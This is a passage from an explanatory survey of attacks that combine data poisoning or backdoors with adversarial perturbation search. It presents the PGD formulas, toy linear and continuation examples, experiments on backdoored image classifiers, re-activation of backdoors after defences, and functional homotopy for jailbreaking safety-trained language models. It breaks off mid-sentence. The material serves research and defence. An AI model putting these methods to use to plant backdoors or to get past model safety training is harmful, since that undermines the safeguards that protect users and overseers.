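# Attacks that combine data poisoning or backdoors with adversarial perturbation search

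## What do poisoning, backdoors and evasion mean, and how can they be combined?

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against them. In the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), poisoning is tampering with the examples or parameters during training, and evasion is altering an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. Both kinds of attack are older than modern neural networks. Researchers showed in 2004 how to get messages past linear spam filters, and in 2006 how to corrupt the training of a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Since then, research on poisoning and research on evasion have mostly been separate. In a combined attack, the attacker changes a model through training and then searches for an input that misleads the changed model.

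### A classifier and the search for adversarial examples

A classifier is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and outputs a probability for each class. The parameters $\theta$ are numbers, often millions of them. Training needs examples with known labels $y$ and a loss $\ell(x,y;\theta)$, which is small when the model gives $y$ a high probability. Ordinary training holds the examples fixed and adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss is low.

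An attacker can use the same loss for other ends. In evasion, $\theta$ stays fixed and the input moves. The attacker takes an ordinary input $x_0$, picks a target class $t$, and solves

$$x_* = \arg\min_{\|x-x_0\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x,t;\theta).$$

The attacker searches all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the original for the input $x_*$ with the lowest loss towards the target class $t$. The distance $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Image experiments usually measure distance with the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 lets every pixel change by up to 0.03. If the model assigns $x_*$ to class $t$, then $x_*$ is an adversarial example.

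The standard way to run this search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \ell(x^{(k)},t;\theta)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel, and the update moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the opposite direction. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step with a plus sign because they increase the loss for the true label instead of reducing the loss for a chosen target. Both versions are common.

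"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports an experiment that ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images, drawn from benchmark sets of handwritten digits and small photographs. The end points lay far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered. The starting point therefore made little difference to how good the result was for an attacker with full access to image classifiers like these. A combined attack that promises a better start would have to prove useful in other settings, for instance with a smaller budget, with fewer steps, or on inputs such as text, where gradients are a poor guide.

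PGD needs gradients, so the attacker must have access to the model's parameters, which NIST calls white-box access. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and gray-box access covers everything in between. Without gradients, an attacker can query the victim model (recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries) or run PGD on a surrogate model and try the result on the victim. The second approach works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

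### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning moves $\theta$. The attacker seldom sets the parameters by hand, so the problem has two levels, which Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, write in roughly this form:

$$\min_{X_p}\ \ell(x_t,t;\theta')\quad\text{where}\quad \theta'=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in X_p\cup X_c}\ell(x,y;\theta).$$

The attacker chooses poisoned examples $X_p$, which the victim trains on together with the clean examples $X_c$. The attacker hopes that the resulting parameters $\theta'$ classify a particular input $x_t$ as class $t$. Choosing the poisons takes a lot of computation, because evaluating each set means simulating the training that follows. Attackers who control the training process can adjust $\theta$ directly. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences, distinguishes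 attackers who can only manipulate the data from those who run the training and can learn the trigger and the weights together.

Some poisoning degrades a model across the board, and some aims at a handful of chosen inputs. A backdoor is subtler, because the model behaves normally until an input carries the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a user who outsources training, tests the returned model on held-out data, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a set threshold. The attacker therefore has two goals, to pass that test and to control the output whenever the trigger is present. In its simplest form the training objective has one term for each:

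$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(x,y;\theta)\;+\;\sum_{x\in T}\ell(x+r,t;\theta).$$

Here $D$ is the clean training data, $T$ is a set of inputs that receive the trigger $r$, and $t$ is the target class. An attacker who can only contribute data reaches the same objective by adding mislabelled images that carry the trigger, because the victim's training then minimises both sums. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier that classified a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

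### A worked example

A linear classifier with two features is enough to show how the two kinds of change trade against each other. Let the score of an input be

$$s(x)=2x_1+x_2-3,$$

and let the classifier choose the target class whenever the score is positive. The boundary is the line $2x_1+x_2=3$. The input $x_0=(0.5,\,0.5)$ has a score of −1.5, so it sits safely in the other class.

Both weights are positive, so every PGD step adds $\alpha$ to both features. With $\alpha=0.1$, each step raises the score by 0.3. After five steps the score is exactly 0, and the sixth step moves the input across the boundary to $(1.1,\,1.1)$, where the score is 0.3. The attacker has changed each feature by 0.6. With finer steps, any change over 0.5 would have been enough, because 0.5 is the 1.5 points needed to reach the boundary divided by the sum of the weights.

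Now suppose the attacker has poisoned the model, moving the constant from −3 to −2.1. The score of $x_0$ rises to −0.6, so the input still gets the correct label without a perturbation. But three steps are now enough to reach $(0.8,\,0.8)$ and a score of 0.3, and the smallest sufficient change has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2.

Even without any perturbation, the shift changes the class of every input for which $2x_1+x_2$ lies between 2.1 and 3, such as $(0.9,\,0.6)$. If many real inputs fall in that strip, accuracy drops and the user may reject the model.

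A backdoor avoids most of this cost by using a part of the input that ordinary data leaves empty. Add a third feature $x_3$ that is always 0 in clean inputs, like a corner pixel that is always black, and give it a weight of 4:

$$s(x)=2x_1+x_2+4x_3-3.$$

Clean inputs get the same scores as they did on the original model. Setting $x_3=1$ adds 4 to the score of any input, so it raises the score of $x_0$ from −1.5 to 2.5.

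The planted weight also helps an attacker who never uses the full trigger. If PGD may change all three features by the same amount, the amount it needs falls from 0.5 to 1.5/7, or about 0.21. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the same effect in neural networks, where a backdoor creates a region that brings the target class closer to inputs of other classes, so a weaker perturbation can cause them to be misclassified as the target.

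### A trigger as a shared perturbation

In the backdoor objective, the trigger is a perturbation $r$ added to the input as $x+r$, with the same $r$ for every $x$. Its counterpart in evasion research is the universal perturbation, a single small pattern that makes a normally trained network misclassify most images. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) treats the trigger as a universal perturbation, and *TABOR* (2019), a paper on detecting backdoors, classes images containing a trigger as a special kind of adversarial example.

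The main difference between evasion and backdoors is that an evasion attacker fits the pattern to an existing model, while a backdoor attacker can choose the pattern in advance, such as a sticker or a logo, and training fits the model to it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this is why evasion patterns tend to look like irregular noise. Goldblum and colleagues add that the same trigger works on different models trained on the same poisoned data, and they judge evasion perturbations designed to work across models to be less effective.

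The comparison is exact only when the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every input. At least six of the 20 attacks that Wu and colleagues implemented use triggers that vary with the input, and several alter the image in ways other than adding a pattern. In those cases the inputs share a rule for changing them rather than a fixed pattern. Triggers can also exceed the perturbation budget of an evasion attack, since a bright sticker makes large changes to a few pixels.

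### Four designs for a combined attack

A plain backdoor attack involves both training and inference, and NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both training and test data. But at inference the attacker only adds a known pattern to the input. The designs below add a search for adversarial perturbations, and they differ widely in what the attacker has to control.

In a **poisoned-victim attack**, the victim runs the poisoned model, and the attacker searches for a perturbation that works on it. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes one such attack, AdvTrojan, in which a planted backdoor and an adversarial perturbation have to act together. The attacker must either influence the victim's training or supply it with a pre-trained model, and must also be able to alter inputs later. An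 attacker who trained the model can keep a copy and easily compute gradients on it. This advantage shrinks if the victim retrains the model before using it, or if the attacker contributed only data.

In one combination, the attacker weakens a private copy of the victim's model and leaves the original untouched. The attacker retrains the copy so that the desired output is easier to obtain, finds an input that works on it, and then uses that input on the original. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models a method that relies on a chain of such easier problems. The attacker needs either the victim's parameters or a surrogate model to retrain, and a way to submit inputs to the victim's model. Because the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's training, screening the training data won't reveal the attack.

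This detour doesn't help in the linear example. The search on the shifted model stopped at $(0.8,\,0.8)$, which the original model scores at −0.6, so the input fails on the original model. Continuing from that point takes three more steps, for a total of six, the same as the direct search. A linear model has the same gradient direction everywhere, so searching the shifted model first follows the same path. The detour can help only when there are curved boundaries, poor local solutions or inputs that can't change smoothly.

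In **alternating optimisation**, the attacker improves the input while holding the model fixed, then retrains the model while holding the input fixed, and repeats. Pang and colleagues call this input-model co-optimisation. It requires more of the attacker than the other designs do. In its basic form, the attacker must know which inputs to target before releasing the model, be able to retrain it many times, and get the final version into the victim's system. At inference, the attacker must also present the matching input.

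**A search from a known trigger.** In the fourth design, the attacker tries to reactivate a backdoor after a defender has treated the model, for example by fine-tuning it on clean samples, so that the original trigger no longer works. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, start from the original trigger and search for a small change to it, the same for all inputs, that works on the treated model. Their attacker knows the original trigger and can alter inputs, but cannot modify the treated model. They consider three levels of access: the attacker has the model's parameters, can query the model for its scores, or has to imitate the defence on private models and hope that the new trigger transfers.

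### How experiments measure these attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the output the attacker wants. Inputs that already belong to the target class should be excluded, because they would count as successes even without an attack. Definitions of success vary. Pang and colleagues require the model's confidence in the target class to pass a threshold, such as 0.75 or 0.9, which can be much harder than making the target the top guess when a task has many classes.

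Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs, and it is usually most useful to report how far it drops compared with an unpoisoned model. A small drop can hide many changed predictions, because the poisoned model may get some inputs wrong that the unpoisoned model got right, and others right that it got wrong. Pang and colleagues therefore measure the share of reference inputs on which the two models' predictions differ.

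Whether a backdoor trigger is larger than an evasion perturbation can depend on the norm used to measure them. In the linear example, evasion on the original model changed two features by 0.6 each, while the trigger changed one feature by 1. The trigger is larger under $L_\infty$, which takes the largest single change (1 against 0.6), but smaller under $L_1$, which adds up all the changes (1 against 1.2).

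A search step is one gradient update or, for a black-box attacker, one query to the victim model. If a search begins on a weakened copy, a fair count includes the steps taken there. In the linear example, counting only the last three steps would make this approach look twice as fast as the direct search. Step counts also leave out retraining the model, which can take far more work than the search.

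## What does adversarial search find in a model that has a backdoor?

In the linear example, the weight planted for the trigger also helped a PGD search that never applied the full trigger. Several groups have looked for the same effect in neural networks by running ordinary PGD on backdoored image classifiers, with conflicting results. In some experiments, a large share of the perturbed images were classified as the backdoor's target class, although the search was not targeted at that class. In another, the target class was among the least common outcomes.

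Most of these experiments use untargeted PGD, which raises the loss for the true label and accepts any wrong class. This objective doesn't refer to the backdoor's target class, so any tendency for the errors to favor that class has to come from the model. If the errors were spread evenly in a classifier with $K$ classes, each wrong class would receive $1/(K-1)$ of them, or about 11% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred.

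### Perturbed images that drift to the target class

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They used WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. They then ran an untargeted adversarial search on 10,000 images, and the model classified more than 40% of the perturbed images as the backdoor's target class. On a clean model, the errors were spread almost evenly across the classes. The researchers repeated the test with each of the ten classes as the target, and the most common wrong class changed to match, which rules out the explanation that one class is easy to reach in any model.

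The same pattern appeared with other triggers, including a faint overlay image (Blend) and stripes (SIG), and on a traffic-sign benchmark. It also appeared with backdoors that send each class to the next one instead of sending everything to a single target. The models were all versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, added ten classes of larger photographs from ImageNet. It reports the drift under both the $L_\infty$ norm and the $L_2$ norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The drift persisted when they replaced PGD with the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. However, Mu and colleagues set the search hyperparameters separately for each backdoor, so their results don't show how strong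 the drift would be under one fixed budget.

The researchers also compared features, the numbers that an inner layer of a network computes from an image. Here, that layer was the last convolutional layer, just before the final classification. Mu and colleagues measured the distance between the features of triggered images and those of adversarial examples. For WaNet, the distance was 48.1 when the adversarial examples came from a clean model and 15.9 when they came from the backdoored one. For Blend, the distances were 124.2 and 75.1. Niu and colleagues measured how far the backdoored model's adversarial examples were from triggered images and from a clean model's adversarial examples. For BadNets, which pastes a small patch onto the image, these distances were 0.97 and 2.09.

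They speculate that poisoning creates "backdoor neurons" that respond to the trigger, and that a later search tends to activate the same neurons. The distances are weak evidence for this because the layer they measured feeds directly into the classification, so two images that the model puts in the same class will tend to have similar features there, whatever the cause. The model put a large share of the adversarial examples, and nearly all the triggered images, in the target class.

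### What the theory guarantees

Both papers also give a theorem for a linear classifier with an additive trigger $P$. Suppose that the attacker poisons $n$ examples and that the classifier separates the clean training examples with a margin $\tau$. Write $r_P$ for the part of the adversarial perturbation $r$ that points along the trigger. Then, for a small enough budget,

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|}\ \ge\ \frac{c\,n|P|^2}{\sqrt{c^2n^2|P|^4+\left(n|P|^2+b\right)^2}},\qquad c=\sqrt2-1,\quad b=\frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}.$$

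The bound gets stronger as the margin grows, because the term $b$ shrinks. More poisoned examples or a larger trigger also strengthen it, because they make $n|P|^2$ larger relative to $b$.

Niu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger, but the bound supports a weaker claim. Even with $b=0$, the right-hand side is only $c/\sqrt{c^2+1}$, or about 0.38, so a perturbation at 67.5 degrees to the trigger would satisfy it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a random direction in that space would typically have about 2% of its length along the trigger. The theorem therefore shows that the perturbation aligns with the trigger much more than chance would produce, though only for linear models, and most of the perturbation could still point elsewhere.

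### An untargeted search that misses the backdoor

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found that untargeted adversarial search did not drift toward the backdoor's target class. They fine-tuned the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They planted four types of backdoor: BadNets with a white 3×3-pixel square, Blend, WaNet, and Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for every image. Their untargeted PGD took 20 steps with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, about 0.03. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models it caused many errors, but the target class was among the least common wrong answers. With WaNet, only 1.03% of perturbed images were classified as the target class, about a tenth of what an even spread across classes would give.

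Their explanation is that an untargeted search crosses the nearest decision boundary, and the backdoor's region is not near most images. If so, a defender who sees no drift can't conclude that the model is clean.

PGD aimed at the target class usually succeeded. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, its success rate was 98% on models backdoored with BadNets, 97% with Blend and 99% with WaNet, but only 22% with Input-Aware. Raising the budget to 32/255 increased the Input-Aware rate to 94%. PGD was less successful on Tiny ImageNet, where its success rates ranged from 11% to 92% at the smaller budget and from 69% to 98% at the larger one.

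PGD also defeats ordinary networks, so a high success rate doesn't show that the search used the backdoor. In tests by Niu and colleagues, a normally trained CIFAR-10 model was only 0.01% accurate under PGD. Abad and colleagues did not run the targeted search on their clean models, so their figures don't show how much of the success came from the backdoor.

### The feature-guided attack

Abad and colleagues recognised that a targeted search might reach the target class by a route that has nothing to do with the backdoor. They designed a feature-guided attack to force the search onto the backdoor's route. It begins with clean images that the model classifies correctly. The researchers add the original trigger to each one and compute the average features with and without it, $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the backdoor direction:

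$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|_2}.$$

The attack then searches for an input that scores well on two counts at once:

$$J(x)=-\ell(x,t;\theta)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle.$$

The first term rewards a confident prediction of the target class $t$. The second, weighted by $\beta$, rewards features $\varphi(x)$ that lie far along the backdoor direction. The attack is plain targeted PGD when $\beta=0$. The main experiments used $\beta=1$, 200 steps and a budget of 32/255.

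The guided attack succeeded on 92% to 100% of images for the four CIFAR-10 backdoors on ResNet-18. With WaNet it reached 100%, although the original trigger worked only 60% of the time. Plain targeted PGD did at least as well at the same budget for every combination of dataset and backdoor on ResNet-18, so the guidance was not the reason the attack succeeded. On Tiny ImageNet with BadNets, for example, plain PGD succeeded on 93% of images and the guided attack on 89%.

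The guided examples did align more closely with $d$ than those from targeted PGD, and the gap widened as $\beta$ increased. But alignment is weak evidence that an attack uses the backdoor. The researchers computed $d$ from the last layer of features, and it points from ordinary images towards images that the model assigns to the target class. Any successful attack on that class is likely to move in roughly the same direction. Their formal definition of the backdoor region has a similar problem, since it covers all features that the model classifies as the target, including those of genuine images of that class.

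The paper calls the resulting inputs "alternative triggers", but the attack optimises a separate perturbation for each image, so they are closer to adversarial examples than to a pattern that an attacker can add to any input. Computing $d$ requires the original trigger, so the attack is more useful for studying backdoors than as a method for an outsider. The researchers used it to test CIFAR-10 models that they had repaired with two published defences. The repairs cut the success rate of the original triggers to between 8% and 21%, but the guided attack still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the backdoor survived. Without results from the same attack on clean models, though, ordinary vulnerability to perturbations could explain much of the attack's success.

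### Backdoor directions inside vision transformers

Earlier layers offer a better test because they are further from the final decision. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of PGD with those of the trigger at each layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and passes information between them through a series of blocks. A class token collects the information used for the prediction. The researchers took trained 12-block models (ViT-B-16) from BackdoorBench. At each layer they computed a backdoor direction in the same way as $d$, by averaging the difference between triggered and clean versions of the same images.

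The researchers first tested whether these directions control the backdoor. Across 33 models, adding the direction to the activations of clean images caused an average of 94% of them to be classified as the target class. Removing it from the model's weights cut the trigger's success rate from 98% to 7% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. These results are stronger evidence than similarity alone because they show that changing the direction changes the model's behaviour.

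The researchers then ran PGD from 3,200 clean images, with five steps and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table gives the share of images that ended in the target class when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data. A dash marks an untested combination.

| Backdoor | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 19.6% | 7.6% | – |
| TrojanNN | fixed pattern in one area | 17.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
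| Blend | fixed overlay image | 19.5% | 0.2% | – |
| Input-Aware | different pattern for each image | – | 0% | – |
| SSBA | faint pattern that varies by image | 15.9% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 37.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| BPP | reduced colour detail | 20.5% | 41.5% | – |
| *Even spread* | | *11.1%* | *1.0%* | *0.5%* |

On CIFAR-10, the target class received more than an even share of the adversarial images with every backdoor, and the share for WaNet was close to the 40% that Niu and colleagues found. The smaller excesses are harder to interpret because all the models had the same target class, which may be easy to reach without a backdoor. On CIFAR-100, the target class received a large share only with BPP. Its share also exceeded an even split with BadNets and WaNet, but other classes received similar numbers of images. The effect could also be unstable. With SSBA on Tiny ImageNet,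 the share fell from 69.5% to 3.8% when the poisoning rate fell from 10% to 5%.

Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether PGD had used the backdoor by measuring the cosine similarity between the change it made to the class token and the backdoor direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In the CIFAR-100 model with WaNet, the average similarity at layer 6 was 0.68 for images that had landed in the target class and −0.13 for the rest. For BPP the figures were 0.80 and 0.23. For BadNets they were 0.05 and 0.06, so PGD reached the target class without following the backdoor direction in the middle of the network. The two groups of BadNets images differed only in the last layers, and the researchers attribute that difference mostly to the prediction itself.

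A drift towards the target class doesn't prove that the search is using the backdoor. With WaNet on CIFAR-10, 38% of images drifted towards the target class, but their average similarity at layer 7 was only 0.21.

The researchers also ran PGD from triggered images, this time with 15 steps. In the CIFAR-10 model with BadNets, 68% of images returned to their original class. In the late layers, the change pointed almost exactly opposite to the backdoor direction, both for these images and for those that ended up in another class. So when the backdoor is already active, an untargeted search tends to switch it off, even for a patch trigger that the search doesn't find from clean images.

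### Working triggers from a smoothed classifier

A search with a larger budget and a smoother model can find patch triggers without prior knowledge. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, extracted working triggers from poisoned ImageNet classifiers without the original trigger or any training data. They needed the model, some test images and a person to look at the results.

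The method first smooths the classifier by adding random noise to many copies of an image, passing each copy through a denoiser, and combining the classifier's predictions. Tiny changes to the input then have little effect, so an adversarial perturbation has to contain visible structure. The next step is an untargeted search on the smoothed model with $L_2$ budgets of 20 and 60. The triggers in these experiments were patches of 30×30 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ change of 52 is enough to turn a patch of that size from black to white, so the larger budget lets the search draw something like the trigger.

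Images perturbed to fool poisoned models contained dense spots of colour that were much rarer in images perturbed to fool a clean model. The researchers either cropped a spot or made a new patch from its colours, then pasted it onto other images and tested the original, unsmoothed classifier. On a multi-class classifier poisoned with BadNets, their best patch had an attack success rate of 89%, compared with 73% for the original trigger. For each of six classifiers, covering three poisoning methods, they found a patch with a higher success rate than the original trigger. The comparison somewhat favours the new patches because it uses the best of several patches but only one original trigger.

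Sun and colleagues also ran a control that Abad and colleagues left out. They applied the whole procedure to a clean classifier, and the two resulting patches caused error rates of only 8% and 2%. The patches from the backdoored classifier are therefore unlikely to be ordinary adversarial patches that would work on any model. They also count as triggers because one patch works on many images.

The extracted patches often looked nothing like the original trigger. In one test, the researchers used a black and white trigger in a classifier that had to recognise pandas, so that the trigger's colours would not stand out. The spots of colour disappeared, but noisy crops from a search with a budget of 100 still worked 89% and 83% of the time, compared with 76% for the original trigger.

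### Why the experiments disagree

Niu and colleagues and Abad and colleagues disagree most on WaNet on CIFAR-10, where more than 40% of perturbed images reached the target class in one study and 1% in the other. Both searches were untargeted, so targeting can't explain the difference. Trigger type can't explain it either, since both results are for WaNet, but it clearly matters elsewhere. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) sorts triggers by how much of the image they cover and whether they vary between images. BPP, WaNet and SSBA, the backdoors that PGD followed most closely in vision transformers, all use faint triggers that cover the whole image and vary between images. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 is large enough to imitate a faint change across the image, but it allows each pixel to change by only 3% of its range, which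 is too little to reproduce a white square.

The choice of norm could matter for triggers concentrated in a few pixels. In the three-feature linear example, an $L_2$ search follows the gradient $(2,1,4)$, so the change in the trigger feature is 87% of the perturbation's length. An $L_\infty$ search changes all three features equally, which reduces that figure to 58%. But Niu and colleagues report the drift under both norms, so the norm alone doesn't explain why the drift was missing in the later study.

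Architecture is an equally poor explanation. Both groups used versions of ResNet-18, and the vision transformers, which differ much more in architecture, also showed the drift for WaNet on CIFAR-10.

The strength of the backdoor looks like a more promising explanation. The WaNet model that Niu and colleagues attacked had a clean accuracy of 94%, and its trigger worked 99.5% of the time. The corresponding figures for Abad and colleagues were 79% and 60%. This difference may come from the training, since Dunnett and colleagues class WaNet as an attack in which the attacker controls the training process, whereas Abad and colleagues assume standard training on poisoned data. The vision transformer results offer some support for the role of backdoor strength. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, the trigger's success rose from 40% to 79% to 86% as the poisoning rate increased, and the share of perturbed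 images in the target class rose from 0.6% to 5.5% to 7.6%.

A strong backdoor isn't enough to make the search favour the target class, though. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the BadNets trigger worked 97% of the time, but their untargeted search didn't favour its target class. In a CIFAR-100 transformer where the SSBA trigger worked 98% of the time, PGD sent one image out of 3,200 to the target class. The remaining possible explanation is the search settings, which Mu and colleagues adjusted to each backdoor and the later studies did not. Separating these explanations would require running the same search, with the same budget and number of steps, on clean models and on models with backdoors of different strengths.

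### What a search gains without knowing the trigger

An attacker who finds a backdoored model but knows nothing about its trigger can sometimes learn the target class by running an untargeted search and seeing which class the perturbed images drift toward. This method is unreliable because the drift may be weak or absent, and images may drift toward a class for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Mu and colleagues used the resemblance between adversarial and triggered images to build a defence.

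An attacker who knows the target class can run a targeted search for it, and will usually succeed if the perturbation budget is large enough. It is much less clear that the backdoor makes this easier, because none of these experiments measured whether a targeted search needs a smaller budget or fewer steps on a backdoored model than on a comparable clean one. A combined attack would need that advantage. The low success rate for Input-Aware at 8/255 is a reason not to assume that every backdoor helps.

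Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence of a real gain, because their patches worked on poisoned classifiers and failed on a clean one. An attacker needs the model's parameters and a perturbation budget far above the usual limits to make such a patch, and the patch is plainly visible, but the attacker doesn't need to recover the original trigger. Keeping the trigger secret therefore doesn't give whoever planted the backdoor exclusive control of the model.

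## Why can a weakened model be a better place to start the search?

In the linear example, a search that began on the weakened model took six steps in total, the same as a direct search on the original. Starting on a weakened model can save effort only if the direct search gets stuck, as searches over text often do. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't adjust a token slightly along a gradient, the way PGD adjusts a pixel. The best evidence on weakened starting points therefore comes from language models, although the underlying idea has long been used in optimisation.

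### Continuation methods

A continuation method, also known as a homotopy method, turns one hard problem into a chain of problems that get gradually harder. Suppose the aim is to minimise $f(x)$. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization*, write the chain as a function $H(x,t)$ with

$$H(x,0)=g(x),\qquad H(x,1)=f(x),$$

where $g$ is easy to minimise. The method minimises $g$, then increases $t$ in steps and begins each new search at the previous solution. Each of those searches has a warm start. A cold start goes straight to $f$ from an arbitrary point.

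A toy problem shows how the chain can help. Let $x$ be a whole number and let the loss be

$$L_p(x)=\min(3,\ \max(0,\ p-x)).$$

The attacker succeeds when the loss is 0, which happens once $x$ is at least $p$. A larger $p$ therefore represents a stronger model. Each move changes $x$ by 1 and must lower the loss.

At $p=8$, a search from $x=0$ can't move. The gap between $x$ and $p$ is 8, so the cap holds the loss at 3, and it is also 3 at both neighbouring points. This plateau extends up to $x=5$, where a step to 6 lowers the loss to 2.

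The chain $p=2,4,6,8$ avoids the plateau. At $p=2$ the loss at $x=0$ is 2, and two moves bring the search to $x=2$, where the loss is 0. Raising $p$ to 4 increases the loss there to 2, which is below the cap, and two more moves reach $x=4$. The search reaches $x=8$ after eight moves. Jumping straight from $p=2$ to $p=8$ fails because the gap of 6 puts the search back on the plateau. Any gap of up to 3 gives the search a slope to follow, so the shorter chain $p=3,6,8$ would also work.

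*A Continuation Method for Discrete Optimization* (2018) makes the easy problems another way, by averaging the loss over random walks from each point. It uses long walks for the easy problems and short ones for the hard problems. In the toy problem at $p=8$, a five-step walk from $x=0$ can't get past 5, so the average loss is 3. From $x=1$, one walk in 32 ends at 6, which brings the average down to about 2.97. The search now has a slope at its starting point, but the slope is so slight that measuring it takes many walks.

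Warm starts provably help on some problems. *Homotopy Smoothing for Non-Smooth Problems with Lower Complexity than $O(1/\epsilon)$* (2016) presents a method for minimizing functions with kinks, which it rounds off by an amount $\mu$. A small $\mu$ gives an accurate answer but makes the minimum slow to find, so the method starts with a large $\mu$, runs a fixed number of iterations, divides $\mu$ by a constant and continues from where it stopped. The guarantee depends on a local error bound, which ensures that a point with nearly the lowest value is also close to a true solution. Without a condition like this, a good result on an easy problem may be far from any solution to the next one.

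The solutions to the problems in the chain must also connect. Lin and colleagues cite a theorem for the case where the easy problems average $f$ over Gaussian noise. If $f$ is smooth enough, and $f$ and its derivatives are integrable, a continuous path leads from any flat point of the easiest problem to a flat point of $f$, though not necessarily the lowest one. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (2023) notes that in general there may be no such path, and that it isn't always clear how to construct the chain.

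### Functional homotopy

Text has no continuous path between one token and the next, but a model's parameters do vary continuously. Wang and colleagues built functional homotopy on this difference. They write the loss as $F(p,x)$, a function of both the parameters $p$ (previously $\theta$) and the input $x$. Functional homotopy changes the two in turn:

1. Fix a starting input $\bar{x}$ and train the parameters by gradient descent from the original $p_0$ until $F(p_t,\bar{x})$ falls below a threshold $a$. The starting input now succeeds on the weakened model $p_t$.
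2. Keep the intermediate models $p_0,p_1,\dots,p_t$, which are known as checkpoints.
3. Go back along the checkpoints from $p_{t-1}$ to $p_0$. At each one, start from the last input found and search for an input that meets the threshold.

The search in the final step can be as simple as picking a position in the input, trying random tokens there, keeping the best replacement and repeating. Unlike alternating optimisation, this method trains the weakened models once and then only searches for inputs.

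The argument for the method concerns the set of inputs that succeed at each checkpoint,

$$S_p^a=\{x : F(p,x)\le a\}.$$

Neighbouring checkpoints differ by one training update, so their solution sets should largely overlap. If the update changes the loss at any input by at most $\delta$, an input that meets the threshold $a$ at one checkpoint has a loss of at most $a+\delta$ at the next. In the toy problem, raising $p$ by 2 raises the loss by at most 2, which keeps the search below the cap.

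The bound limits how much progress the search loses, but doesn't guarantee that the search can regain it. There may be no single-token replacement that lowers the loss, and the nearest solution may differ in many tokens.

The toy solution sets are also neater than real ones, because every $x$ that succeeds at $p=8$ succeeds at every smaller $p$. To check whether language models behave the same way, Wang and colleagues took 50 inputs that worked on an original model and tried them on its weakened checkpoints. On Vicuna, whose safety training is weak, the inputs transferred well. On Llama-2 and Llama-3, they often failed on checkpoints far from the original, even though those checkpoints were easier to attack. Weakening a model can therefore remove some solutions while adding many others.

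### How hard is the direct search?

Wang and colleagues also prove that finding the best input is NP-hard if the search may assume nothing about the model's structure. This means that a fast method for the task would also give a fast method for a huge family of logic, routing and scheduling problems for which no fast general method is known. The proof builds a small neural network out of a logic puzzle. Take the puzzle

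$$(A\ \text{or}\ B\ \text{or not}\ C)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not}\ A\ \text{or}\ B\ \text{or}\ C),$$

and let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. The network adds up the terms in each bracket and limits the total to 1:

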